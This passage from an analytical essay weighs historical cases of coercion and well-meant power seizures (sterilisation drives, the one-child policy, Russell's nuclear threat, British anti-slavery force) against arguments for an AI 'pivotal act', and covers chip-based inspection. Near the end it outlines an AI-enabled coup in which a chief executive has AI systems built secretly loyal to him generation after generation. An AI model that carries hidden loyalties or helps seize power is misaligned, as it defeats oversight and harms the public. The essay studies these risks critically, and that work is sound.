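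Coercion also seems to have made parents distrust doctors. Pelras and Renk compared children born after the drive with older siblings and with older children in the same village. In a state that had carried out twice its target of sterilisations, the younger children were about 17% less likely to have received any vaccine. The estimated fall for the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus was twice as large but could more easily be due to chance.

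### China: a target calculated by missile scientists

*Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) shows that coercive birth control in China began a decade before the one-child policy. From the early 1970s, the government made people marry later, wait at least four years between births, and stop at two children in the city or three in the countryside. Local officials recorded women's menstrual cycles and pressed women to have abortions if they became pregnant without permission. The average number of children per woman fell from almost six in 1970 to fewer than three by 1979.

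Song Jian, a missile scientist, argued that this was not enough. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) describes him as a Soviet-trained specialist in cybernetics, the science of controlling machine systems, and a protégé of Mao's trusted science adviser. Song borrowed methods from the Club of Rome, whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* predicted that growth in population and industry would lead to collapse. His team had access to computers, which most Chinese demographers lacked. They claimed that China, which already had almost a billion people, should have 700 million or fewer by about 2080. That would require women to have close to one child each.

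Such a model can show how many people a given birth rate will produce, but not how many people a country will be able to feed in a hundred years or what families will do when officials try to stop them from having children. The answer depended heavily on the figure of 700 million, which was little more than a guess about future food and resources. *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) argues that Song modified the Club of Rome's work "boldly and arbitrarily" and used the prestige of defence science to persuade China's leaders.

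Susan Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* concludes that a few aerospace engineers, including Song Jian, took over China's population policy between 1978 and 1980. Whyte and colleagues draw on her work but note that the leadership was already considering a one-child limit in 1978 because it wanted faster growth in income per person. Song's projections became influential in 1979, so they may have strengthened a decision the leaders were already inclined to make. Under either account, outsiders could not easily challenge his numbers.

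China's one-child policy began in 1980. In 1983 alone, doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, many under compulsion. The limit was so hard to enforce in the countryside that from 1984 the government let most rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. Overall fertility did not fall steadily again until the end of the decade.

### How many births the policy prevented

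Chinese officials claimed that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced this number to an official study from the late 1990s, which projected the slow decline in birth rates between 1950 and 1970 forward in a straight line. The study counted the difference between projected and actual births as births prevented, which came to 338 million for 1970 to 1998. Officials later raised the number to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with the results of the campaign of the 1970s.

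For a better comparison, Whyte and colleagues chose 16 countries without compulsory birth control whose 1970 birth rates were close to China's. The table compares these countries with the official projection and with China's reported birth rate.

| Births per 1,000 people | 1990 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Official projection for China without birth control | 29.7 | 28.4 |
| Average of the 16 countries | 26.6 | 22.0 |
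| China | 21.1 | 15.6 |

The projection was clearly too high, but China's birth rate was well below that of the 16 comparison countries. In 1998 the gap amounted to nearly 8 million births. The demographer Daniel Goodkind used the same countries in 2017 to defend numbers as large as the official one. He calculated that China would have had about 520 million more people by 2015 if its fertility since 1970 had followed theirs. If it had followed that of Vietnam, which had a milder two-child policy, the difference would have been about 360 million. Both figures include the children whom the missing people would have had.

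Whyte and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt such a comparison: China's economy grew much faster than those of the 16 countries. Families generally have fewer children as they become richer and better educated, and fertility in South Korea and Taiwan fell to very low levels without compulsion. At least 70% of China's fertility decline since 1970 came before the one-child policy. Coercion since 1970 probably prevented a very large number of births, but it is much less clear that the one-child policy prevented most of them.

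The Indian state of Kerala lowered its fertility faster than China without compulsion. It missed its sterilisation target during the Emergency, but the economist Amartya Sen pointed out that its fertility fell from 3.0 to 1.8 children per woman between 1979 and 1991, while China's fell from 2.8 to 2.0. Kerala had unusually good health care and schooling for girls, so other poor regions could not have copied it quickly. India as a whole took about three decades longer than China to reach two children per woman, but the predicted famine did not happen.

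### Why China took more than three decades to stop

By the early 1990s Chinese women were having an average of about two children or fewer, yet the general one-child limit lasted until the end of 2015. Voters could not remove the government, and no opposition party could promise to end the policy. The press could report some abuses but could not campaign against the leadership.

Officials also had personal reasons to continue. From around 1990, officials who missed the birth target could be refused promotion or lose their posts even if the local economy was doing well. Fines for extra children funded some local governments' budgets, and a large bureaucracy existed to enforce the limits. The claim that the policy had prevented 400 million births made it look like a historic success. Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province, had allowed two children since the 1980s without a population boom, which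 was evidence against the policy, but critics could do little except present such findings and wait.

Elections only partly explain why China's policy lasted longer than India's. The Chinese Communist Party had officials in every village and could enforce its rules for decades, whereas India's drive was so hasty and chaotic that it might have collapsed anyway. China's leaders also had enough control to soften the policy in 1984 without abandoning it. When they ended the one-child limit, they were worried about an ageing population and a shortage of workers, harms the policy had helped to cause.

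### The Baruch Plan and Russell's threat of war

In 1945 the United States had the only atomic bombs, but its scientists knew that other countries would eventually be able to build them. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed, presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work, inspect countries for secret plants, and punish those that broke the rules. None of the great powers could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the system was working.

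The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy all bombs before agreeing on controls. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's terms would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own research while the Americans kept their bombs. According to Hatz, one explanation for the failure is that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Others include growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, American secrecy and domestic politics. A fairer plan might have failed too, because in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

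The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that while the United States alone had nuclear weapons, it and its allies should demand international control of all serious weapons and threaten war if Stalin refused. He argued that if several countries had nuclear weapons, they would sooner or later fight a war far worse than the Second World War. He thought only an international authority that held all the serious weapons could prevent this, and that the Soviet Union would not join one voluntarily.

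Russell expected Stalin to give in, but in a 1948 letter he accepted that a war might let the Soviet army overrun western Europe, and he still thought it would be worth fighting. He later became a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament and denied having held this view, until he admitted it in a 1959 television interview.

His argument resembles the case for a pivotal act in that a catastrophe seems inevitable, one side has a brief advantage, and its opponent will not agree in time. The advantage was smaller than it looked, because the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union quickly. Even if Stalin had given in, inspectors would have needed access to the whole country for decades, and only a continuing threat of war could have guaranteed that access.

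### Why the absence of nuclear war is weak evidence

The United States never made Russell's threat. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and no country has fought a nuclear war since. A single run of history is weak evidence of how large the risk was, so the absence of war doesn't show that restraint was the right choice. The table shows how likely 77 years without a nuclear war would have been if the risk had been the same every year.

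| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of none in 77 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 5% | 2% |

The long peace is only about twice as likely if the yearly risk of nuclear war was 0.1% as it is if the risk was 1%. But at 1% a year, restraint had a slightly more than even chance of ending in nuclear war, and people today happen to live in a world where it did not.

Several incidents came close enough to nuclear war to make the higher estimates plausible. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it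 was a false alarm.

Survivorship bias also distorts the record. If a nuclear war had destroyed civilisation, few historians would be left to record that restraint had failed, so anyone studying the question is likely to be living after a lucky outcome. The bias is only partial, because many possible nuclear wars would have left plenty of survivors.

The record is stronger evidence against Russell's forecast. He thought nuclear war was close to certain without a world authority, and a risk that high would almost surely have caused a war by now. If the United States had acted on his advice and Stalin had refused, overconfidence in a forecast would have led it to start a terrible war to prevent one that still hasn't happened. The absence of a nuclear war so far doesn't show that restraint was safe.

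### Negotiated control and the test ban

The two governments eventually negotiated limits on their weapons, after each had gained the ability to destroy the other. One of their first aims was to ban nuclear tests. By early 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three inspections a year on each side's territory, and the Americans were asking for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They needed inspections because seismic sensors could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. But an inspector looking for a test site might also see other military secrets.

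Both numbers were political judgments about how much cheating a government could risk missing, not scientific calculations. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty of August 1963 banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Both continued testing underground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

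Later agreements went further. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile bases, and the number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. In 1996 the United Nations adopted a treaty against all nuclear tests, which the United States and China have signed but not ratified. These results took decades and left enough weapons to destroy many cities, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to conquer or rule the other to achieve them.

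Daley expects the same trade-off if the United States and China ever agree to report large AI training runs. Records from data centres could show how companies used their chips, but might also reveal commercial or military secrets. Special hardware could hide some of the details, though hiding more would make cheating harder to detect. MIRI's draft AI treaty would also need to solve this problem.

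### Britain's war on the slave trade

British ships carried just over half of the enslaved Africans taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. In 1807 Parliament banned Britain's own slave trade, and the navy then spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave trades. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) calls this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history and estimates that it took sixty years, about 5,000 British lives and 1.8% of national income a year.

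Most of that cost was lost trade and higher sugar prices. Britain spent only about 0.05% of national income on ships, diplomacy and courts. The larger figure therefore depends on estimates of what British traders and planters would have earned if Britain had stayed in the business. Opponents who exaggerated the cost were still right that abolition was not a disguised way to make money.

The patrols achieved little for a long time. They captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). But slave ships carried roughly 2.1 million people across the Atlantic in the forty years after 1810. Most governments had agreed to ban the trade but would not let British sailors search their ships, so a trader could escape by flying a different flag. In 1846, Britain itself increased demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba when it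 stopped taxing foreign sugar more heavily than its own.

Britain turned to unilateral force against the slave trade when treaties did not work. Parliament authorised searches of Portuguese ships in 1839 and Brazilian ships in 1845. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. Brazil passed a law against the trade that September and enforced it, closing the largest remaining market. Some historians give more credit to Brazilian politics, including fear of slave revolts and of yellow fever, which people blamed on slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape attribute about 80% of the trade's elimination to British efforts, a share that is hard to defend if Brazil had strong reasons of its own to end the trade.

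Britain's coercion against the slave trade worked mainly on countries too weak to fight back, and Britain was much more careful with powerful ones. It suspended a search agreement with France in 1845 after French protests, and twice backed down when the United States objected to searches of its ships. France freed its slaves in 1848 after a revolution, and the United States agreed to mutual searches only in 1862, during its civil war.

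### Why the campaign did not produce a tyranny in Britain

The abolitionists never governed the country. In the early campaigns they could count on about thirty committed members of the House of Commons, so they needed votes from politicians who did not fully share their aims. After the electoral reform of 1832, Protestants outside the Church of England, who formed the core of the movement, made up about 21% of voters. Governments had good reason to please them but could still refuse their demands. In 1850 Parliament voted down a proposal to withdraw the African squadron, so the campaign continued.

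Courts remained independent too. In 1817 a British judge released a French slave ship, the *Le Louis*, because the navy had no right to search foreign ships in peacetime. He condemned the slave trade but held that Britain could not violate other countries' independence to end it. The government had to seek treaties or new laws.

The task also limited the campaign's effect on people in Britain, because the navy could stop ships at sea without watching people's homes or imprisoning political opponents. Outsiders could see whether slave ships were still sailing, so they could tell when the job was done. Cuba banned further slave imports in 1867, and the West Africa Squadron, the main anti-slavery patrol, ended two years later.

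The abolitionists' motives were less reassuring. Many believed that God would punish England for tolerating slavery, and that their understanding of God's will entitled them to reform other societies. Nobody could test these beliefs, but slavery did real and visible harm whether or not they were true. That makes the campaign easier to justify than one based entirely on a forecast.

### From anti-slavery patrols to colonial rule

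Africans had no vote in Parliament and much less protection from British force. Even the people the navy rescued were not always free to choose what happened next. Britain made many of them apprentices in Sierra Leone, recruited some into its army and sent tens of thousands to the Caribbean to work under contract.

In 1851 British ships bombarded Lagos and replaced its king, Kosoko, with a rival who promised to end the slave trade. Ten years later Britain annexed the city, which became a base for its expansion into what is now Nigeria. Kaufmann and Pape argue that Britain could not have been seeking colonial advantages at first, because its West African bases then had almost no use except suppressing the slave trade. They acknowledge that some became useful as coaling stations and entry points inland when European powers divided up Africa in the 1880s.

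The campaign against slavery also gave later conquerors a respectable reason to intervene. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) argues that the campaign produced a new idea of military intervention, which governments later used to justify "civilisational" action. King Leopold II of Belgium presented his rule in the Congo partly as a fight against slave traders, while his agents forced people to collect rubber and killed many who resisted.

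Europeans would probably have conquered much of Africa even without Britain's anti-slavery patrols, because of European rivalry, better weapons, and quinine, which protected them from malaria. France and Germany built empires there with little help from the patrols' bases. The link between suppressing the slave trade and conquest is strongest at Lagos, where a British attack justified as a blow against the trade led within a decade to British rule, which lasted until 1960.

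## Theories of why well-meant seizures of power go wrong

Britain's abolitionists did not set out to rule Lagos, and the deputies who created the Committee of Public Safety did not expect it to guillotine some of them. History shows that good intentions went wrong in these cases, but predicting whether they would go wrong in a situation nobody has faced before requires a theory of the cause. The main candidate causes are the minds of the people who act, the number of groups able to act, the fears of rivals, and the beliefs of the movement.

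### Self-deception about power

Long before he became known for the idea of a pivotal act, Yudkowsky argued that people should not seize power even for good ends. His 2008 essay *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* starts from the familiar revolutionary who overthrows corrupt rulers and becomes corrupt in turn. The argument has five steps:

1. Some of our ancestors sincerely believed that they were morally better than their leaders, took power, used it for themselves and left more children as a result.
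2. People today may have inherited both the sincere belief and the later change in behaviour, without planning either.
3. If so, the feeling that it would be best for everyone if you took power will arise whether or not it is true, so it is weak evidence.
4. Looking harder doesn't help, because a distorted judgment feels like a plain fact about the world.
5. People will therefore do better if they follow a fixed rule than if they judge each case.

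Yudkowsky's rule is "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe". He wants it to apply even when seizing power really would help, because if it covered only cases where seizing power seems to help, a would-be ruler would always say that in his case it really would. Yudkowsky still judges actions by their consequences, but he expects people who keep the rule to do more good than people who calculate the consequences themselves. A creature with the opposite bias, which exaggerated the harm it did to others, would need the opposite rule, because it might otherwise refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

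The evolutionary explanation is a conjecture for which the essay offers no data. But the rule depends only on the weaker claim that people who seize power with good intentions tend to overrate themselves, whatever the reason. Bermeo found that officers who promise to restore democracy seldom do, which gives this claim some support, although some of those officers probably knew they were lying.

The rule also has a drawback, since it would have forbidden the coup by Portugal's officers in 1974. Its defenders have to accept that loss and argue that many more plotters believe they are in the Portuguese officers' position than really are.

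Yudkowsky would not impose the rule on a society of AIs that made well-calibrated estimates, and he thinks a well-designed AI might rightly kill one person to save five if it truly had no better option. In his view, corruption by power is a specific biological adaptation that would not appear in such an AI's code. This exemption seems to allow a way around the rule, because people who can't trust themselves with power could build an AI and give the power to it.

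One reader, commenting on *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, asked whether corruption comes from competition rather than human biology. If so, AIs that competed with each other for resources would face the same pressures, and the exemption for AIs would cover only a single AI in complete control of the world.

A more serious problem is that people would still build the AI, choose its goals and decide when to release it. A company that concludes its own AI should take charge is making the kind of judgment the rule tells people to distrust. Even an AI that perfectly obeyed its makers would only carry out what they wanted. Althaus and colleagues write in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that "an AI aligned with Stalin probably won’t usher in utopia". The exemption therefore does little to justify a pivotal act. Yudkowsky himself now wants governments to act through a treaty.

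### Why the most optimistic group decides

Unilateral action can go wrong even if nobody is selfish or biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, assume that everyone wants the common good and that people overestimate the value of an action as often as they underestimate it. Suppose any of *N* groups could, alone, carry out an act that would do more harm than good. If each group independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging the act beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten groups and a 5% chance of error each, that is about 40%.

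| Groups able to act | Chance that at least one wrongly acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

The unilateralist's curse arises when any member of a group can act alone, because the most enthusiastic member then decides whether the act happens. That member's opinion of the act moves further from the truth as the group grows. A vote is more reliable because it follows something close to the average opinion, which tends to be fairly accurate in a large group.

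One of the paper's examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat's attempt to prevent a catastrophe. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which by the paper's account triggered Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

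Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so. They could share their evidence, hold a vote or defer to existing law. Even without talking to each other or revising their estimates, they could demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In the paper's model, if four groups could act, each should go ahead only when its estimate of the benefit is at least as large as its typical error (one standard deviation). American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference agreed on safety guidelines the following year.

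It is less clear who should vote. If only the groups able to act vote, the result may favour action, because groups that thought the act was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. This would be a problem among AI developers, since people who oppose any attempt at dominance are less likely to be building the most powerful systems. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone the act would affect, but leave the question open.

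Deferring to others can also block something necessary. If ten states must all ratify a good treaty, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has the same 40% chance of failing. An international ban on dangerous AI could fail this way, although the risk would be lower if only the United States and China had to ratify it.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that people who defied the majority have usually done more good than harm. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War. But they reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly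 that a push towards it helped.

None of these four people tried to rule anyone, and Petrov helped by not setting off an escalation. Their record supports rescuing people, dissenting and telling the truth without permission, but it is poor evidence for using force without it. As a reader pointed out in the comments, Ellsberg's case shows a limit to the principle. Many of his colleagues had taken part in what he exposed, so their opposition was weak evidence about the common good. An AI developer could make the same argument about rivals who profit from continuing, but those rivals could also make it about the developer.

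Existing institutions often make such caution unnecessary. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because many later tests exist to catch the dangers. This protection is weakest for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and Armstrong says future AI fits all three categories.

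The 40% figure also assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. AI developers hire from the same universities, read the same papers and often know each other. If all ten groups always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful act would fall back to 5%, but a vote among them would offer no protection because the majority would be wrong too.

### Why rivals attack before they weaken

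An attempt to gain power can also fail because of how other people respond to it. War destroys things both sides value, so two states could in principle agree on the likely result beforehand and avoid the damage. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives reasons why they sometimes don't, including commitment problems, in which a deal would suit both sides but one would later have good reason to break it.

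Suppose two equally strong states share wealth worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. The winner would take the remaining 80, so each state can expect 40 from fighting. Both would prefer to split the wealth evenly and keep 50 each. Now suppose both know that one state will soon be strong enough to win any war. It could then get 80 by fighting, so its neighbour would have to give it 80 to avoid a war and would keep only 20. The declining state does better to attack now, while it can still expect 40. The rising state would promise to keep sharing equally, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it was strong.

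In general, according to *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), if both states care about the long run, the declining one will attack when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the coming drop in its chance of winning and *d* is the share of the wealth that war would destroy. In the example, Δ is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, so the left side is 0.4 and the state attacks. If war would destroy more than a third of the wealth, attacking would not be worthwhile even for a state about to go from equal odds to certain defeat.

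The declining state in this model understands its rival perfectly and may not expect it ever to attack, but fears the peace it will have to accept later. Fearon's main illustration is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but everyone knew that a stronger Russia would be tempted to break that promise, whoever governed it.

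Powell notes that large, rapid shifts in power also explain fighting in models of coups and civil wars. This fits several earlier cases. Russian landowners had little reason to wait quietly while the Bolsheviks consolidated their rule. Robespierre's colleagues brought him down once they had reason to think he would turn on them next. Portugal's officers, by contrast, had a pact with the parties that made it safer to hand over the government.

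Anyone who announces a plan to dominate the world with AI tells every rival that a very large shift in power is coming, and roughly when. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that a race to superintelligence defeats itself. The usual reason for racing is that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, but that prospect also gives everyone else their best reason to attack before the race ends.

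Promises to use the advantage kindly would not reassure rivals. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a better than even chance that the only country to develop superintelligence could overpower all the others. If so, nobody could punish it for breaking an earlier treaty. Soares's hope that a small group would prevent the catastrophe and otherwise leave humanity free has the same problem. The group might be sincere, but outsiders would have to decide whether to resist before they could find out.

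Secrecy would avoid provoking rivals for a while, but it would create the suspicion that Critch describes. It would also add Fearon's other main cause of war, which is that each side has private information about its own strength and an incentive to misrepresent it. Satellites can find a data centre but can't show what is running inside it, so rivals would have to guess.

Such wars would probably be less common than the theory suggests. Fearon accepts that the fear of decline rarely causes a war by itself, and in 1914 German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that an attack might not eliminate a rival's AI programme. Leaders would also hesitate to fight a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. Powell's condition helps explain this hesitation, because a nuclear war would probably destroy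 far more than a third of what the two sides value. The 2026 paper warns that leaders might still take the risk, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

A leading state could also try to make its promises believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) finds this very hard if rivals are confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it, but more feasible if they are unsure. One suggestion is to build an AI that refuses to help its own country overpower others. Rivals would need a way to check that it would refuse and that its owners could not retrain it.

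### Certainty and licence for any means

Althaus and colleagues mostly blame ideological fanaticism, which they define by three traits: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. People who are absolutely certain ignore evidence that their plan is failing. If they also think their opponents are evil, they disregard the harm they do to those opponents. And if they accept any means, no moral rule will stop them. The danger is greatest when all three traits occur together, because a racist who stayed open to evidence might change his mind, and someone who hated his enemies but rejected violence would do much less damage.

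They support this with a count of mass violence since 1800 that leaves out accidental famines and epidemics. Fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest episodes, including those under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo. By their classification, fanatical actors were responsible for 69% of the deaths and democracies for less than 3%.

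These cases were chosen because they ended in atrocities, so the figures don't show how many fanatics commit them. Althaus and colleagues think at least hundreds of millions of people hold fanatical views today, and most of them will never kill anyone. Their definition of fanaticism also includes a willingness to use brutal violence, which guarantees some connection with atrocity. Kim's finding about revolutionary leaders with an exclusionary ideology is better evidence, because that study includes leaders who killed nobody.

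Critics reply that liberal states have taken part in similar crimes out of fear. After a failed coup in October 1965, Indonesia's army and allied militias killed between 500,000 and a million people they accused of being communists. The United States encouraged the army and supplied it with intelligence. American officials believed they were defending freedom and that a communist Indonesia would be a disaster. General Suharto, who led the army, then ruled the country for three decades.

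Defenders of the theory answer that this was fanaticism too, because the anti-communists also saw a struggle between good and evil that justified any means. They add that liberal states can correct themselves, and that the American government later released its documents about the killings. That is a real difference from Stalin's Soviet Union, though the release came decades too late to help the victims. The first reply keeps the theory consistent with the killings by broadening what counts as fanaticism. If officials of an elected government can become fanatics about one danger, a group can't assume it is safe because its members hold moderate views on everything else.

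People can come to accept any means even when they are uncertain. Most people who fear an AI catastrophe don't see their opponents as evil, and many stress their own doubts. But if they think extinction is bad enough, even a modest chance of preventing it may seem to outweigh any harm they do in the attempt.

### Testing the argument from extreme stakes

A simple calculation with invented inputs can test this reasoning. A good future counts as 1, a lasting tyranny as 0.2 and extinction as 0. Suppose a forceful act works 20% of the time and always prevents extinction when it works, but half of its successes end in tyranny. A success is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 on average. Suppose also that a failed attempt makes extinction more likely, perhaps because rivals respond by racing harder. If the act fails or nobody tries it, assume that any future in which humanity survives is good.

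| | Moderate danger | Extreme danger |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without the act | 30% | 90% |
| Extinction risk after a failed attempt | 40% | 92% |
| Score for acting | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.60 | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.184 |
| Score for not acting | 0.70 | 0.10 |

When the danger is moderate, acting is the worse choice even if the plan is certain to work, because the tyrannies it would produce limit its score to 0.6. When the danger is extreme, acting is clearly better, and it would still score slightly higher, 0.104 against 0.10, if every success ended in tyranny. The argument from extreme stakes is therefore valid for someone whose estimates are right. Russell, who thought nuclear war was close to certain without a world authority, was in effect using the right-hand column.

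Between these extremes, the result depends on small differences in the estimates. Suppose the risk of extinction without the act is 50%, so not acting scores 0.50. Acting scores 0.504 if a failed attempt adds two percentage points to that risk, but 0.44 if it adds ten. Nobody knows how to measure such a risk to within eight points, so two honest people could easily reach opposite conclusions.

The person who wants to act usually supplies these estimates, and the theories above give reasons to expect errors that favour acting. Self-deception would make him underestimate the chance that his rule becomes a tyranny. If he forgets that rivals will fight back, he will overestimate the chance of success and underestimate the damage from failure. A fanatic will put the danger close to 100%. Even if ten developers made careful, unbiased estimates, the one with the most alarming figures would be the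 first to act.

None of this proves that the danger is small. A person who decides to do nothing is also relying on estimates, and if the risk is 90%, that decision will probably end in extinction. Asking outsiders to check the figures would remove some of the bias, but they can be complacent and may not have seen the evidence.

The calculation also considers only force and doing nothing. If lawful efforts, such as a treaty or a negotiated pause, could lower the risk from 90% to 80%, they would score 0.20, compared with 0.184 for the forceful act. Someone who shares Wentworth's pessimism about governments will reply that such efforts would lower the risk by much less. Force scores higher if they would lower it by less than about eight points, but the person who favours force will usually be estimating that reduction too.

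## Whether the historical record carries over to AI

Nobody has yet used advanced AI to seize a country or shut down every rival developer. The people in the historical cases fought harms that left survivors, and they relied on soldiers, officials and crowds who could refuse to help. An AI catastrophe might leave no survivors, so the case for drastic action may be stronger than the record suggests. But AI could also do the work of the soldiers and officials, which would remove the check their refusal provided and make drastic action more dangerous than it was in the past.

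### A catastrophe with no second attempt

Indian voters removed Indira Gandhi after the sterilisation drive, and the French Convention repealed the law of 22 Prairial within days of Robespierre's death. The deaths could not be undone, but survivors could correct the mistake, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so. Supporters of drastic action can fairly argue that people who rely on a record of recoverable harms will undervalue preventing an unrecoverable one.

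The argument from extreme stakes depends on an accurate forecast of extinction and a plan that works, though, and higher stakes don't make either more likely. A pivotal act may not allow a second attempt either. If a developer releases an AI strong enough to disable every rival, and the AI has the wrong goals, the act causes the catastrophe it was supposed to prevent. If the AI works but its owners never step down, nobody can undo their takeover.

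A pause is different because people can end it. Suppose governments stopped large training runs for five years and the danger turned out to be imaginary. The world would have gone without five years of benefits, perhaps including cures for people who died in the meantime. That is a serious loss, but development could then resume. The lack of a second chance is therefore a better reason to start early with reversible measures than to do something irreversible at the last moment. This will not much reassure someone who thinks governments will never agree to a pause.

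### Acts that need no government

A technical act could also be much narrower than a revolution. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor without governing Syria, and a developer that disabled its rivals' chips would not have to collectivise farms or abolish a religion. Kim found no significant increase in mass killing under leaders who seized power without trying to transform society. This is a reason to expect a technical act to cause fewer deaths than a social revolution.

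But an act stays narrow only if the danger doesn't come back. Smallpox vaccinators could stop once the disease had died out, because no other species carried the virus. Britain could withdraw its anti-slavery patrols once Brazil and Cuba had closed their markets. A developer that melted AI chips would have to keep policing everyone else, because people would still know how to make more.

Some acts would avoid this problem. If an AI repaired security flaws in other people's computers with their permission, nobody would end up under its owner's orders. But people would still be free to build superintelligence, so the repairs would not be a pivotal act in the usual sense.

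### Whether chip controls can stay narrow

Chips are easier to police than people because so few companies can make them. In Gultasli's interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson, who studies the political effects of AI at the research organisation Forethought, describes the main bottlenecks. No other company comes close to ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines print the most advanced chips, and no competitor can currently match the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Inspectors could watch factories and large data centres without entering anyone's home, whereas India's sterilisation drive had to reach millions of people.

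This advantage will shrink if dangerous AI needs fewer chips. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability to roughly a third each year. Anthropic has informally estimated that improvements after training, such as better use of tools, add another threefold gain. The table shows what would happen if these trends continued, using an invented starting figure of 100,000 chips for a dangerous system today.

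| Years from now | Chips needed, with better training only | Chips needed, with both improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 11,100 | 1,230 |
| 4 | 1,230 | 15 |
| 6 | 137 | Fewer than 1 |
| 8 | 15 | Fewer than 1 |

Inspectors who began with a few enormous sites would have to move on to ordinary companies' server rooms and eventually to single machines, and by then they would be policing a population.

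The trends might not last that long. They come from a period when researchers had more computing power to experiment with every year, and a ban on large training runs would probably slow the trends. The MIRI treaty would also forbid the research itself. That would keep the number of chips needed high, but governments would have to control what scientists study and publish, which is more intrusive than counting chips.

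Chip controls could also miss progress inside buildings that inspectors already know about. Davidson worries most about AI that improves its own software, because this needs no new chips or data centres and outsiders might not notice it. He thinks there is roughly a 50–50 chance that such progress could continue without hitting a bottleneck. To detect it, inspectors would have to examine what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

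Controls on chips can therefore start out much less intrusive than most of the coercion in the historical cases. But they would have to become more intrusive for as long as the safety problem remained unsolved, so the lack of an end date matters more than it first appears.

### How AI could replace the people who refuse

When South Korea's president sent soldiers to seize parliament in 2024, some of them hesitated. Portugal's elected assembly survived because commandos were willing to fight other soldiers. Even Stalin needed a great many people to carry out his orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could end this dependence once it surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. One route would begin inside an AI company:

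1. The chief executive replaces most of the researchers with AI systems that follow instructions. Few people remain who could object or warn outsiders.
2. He orders these systems to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him. Each generation then builds the same loyalty into its successor.
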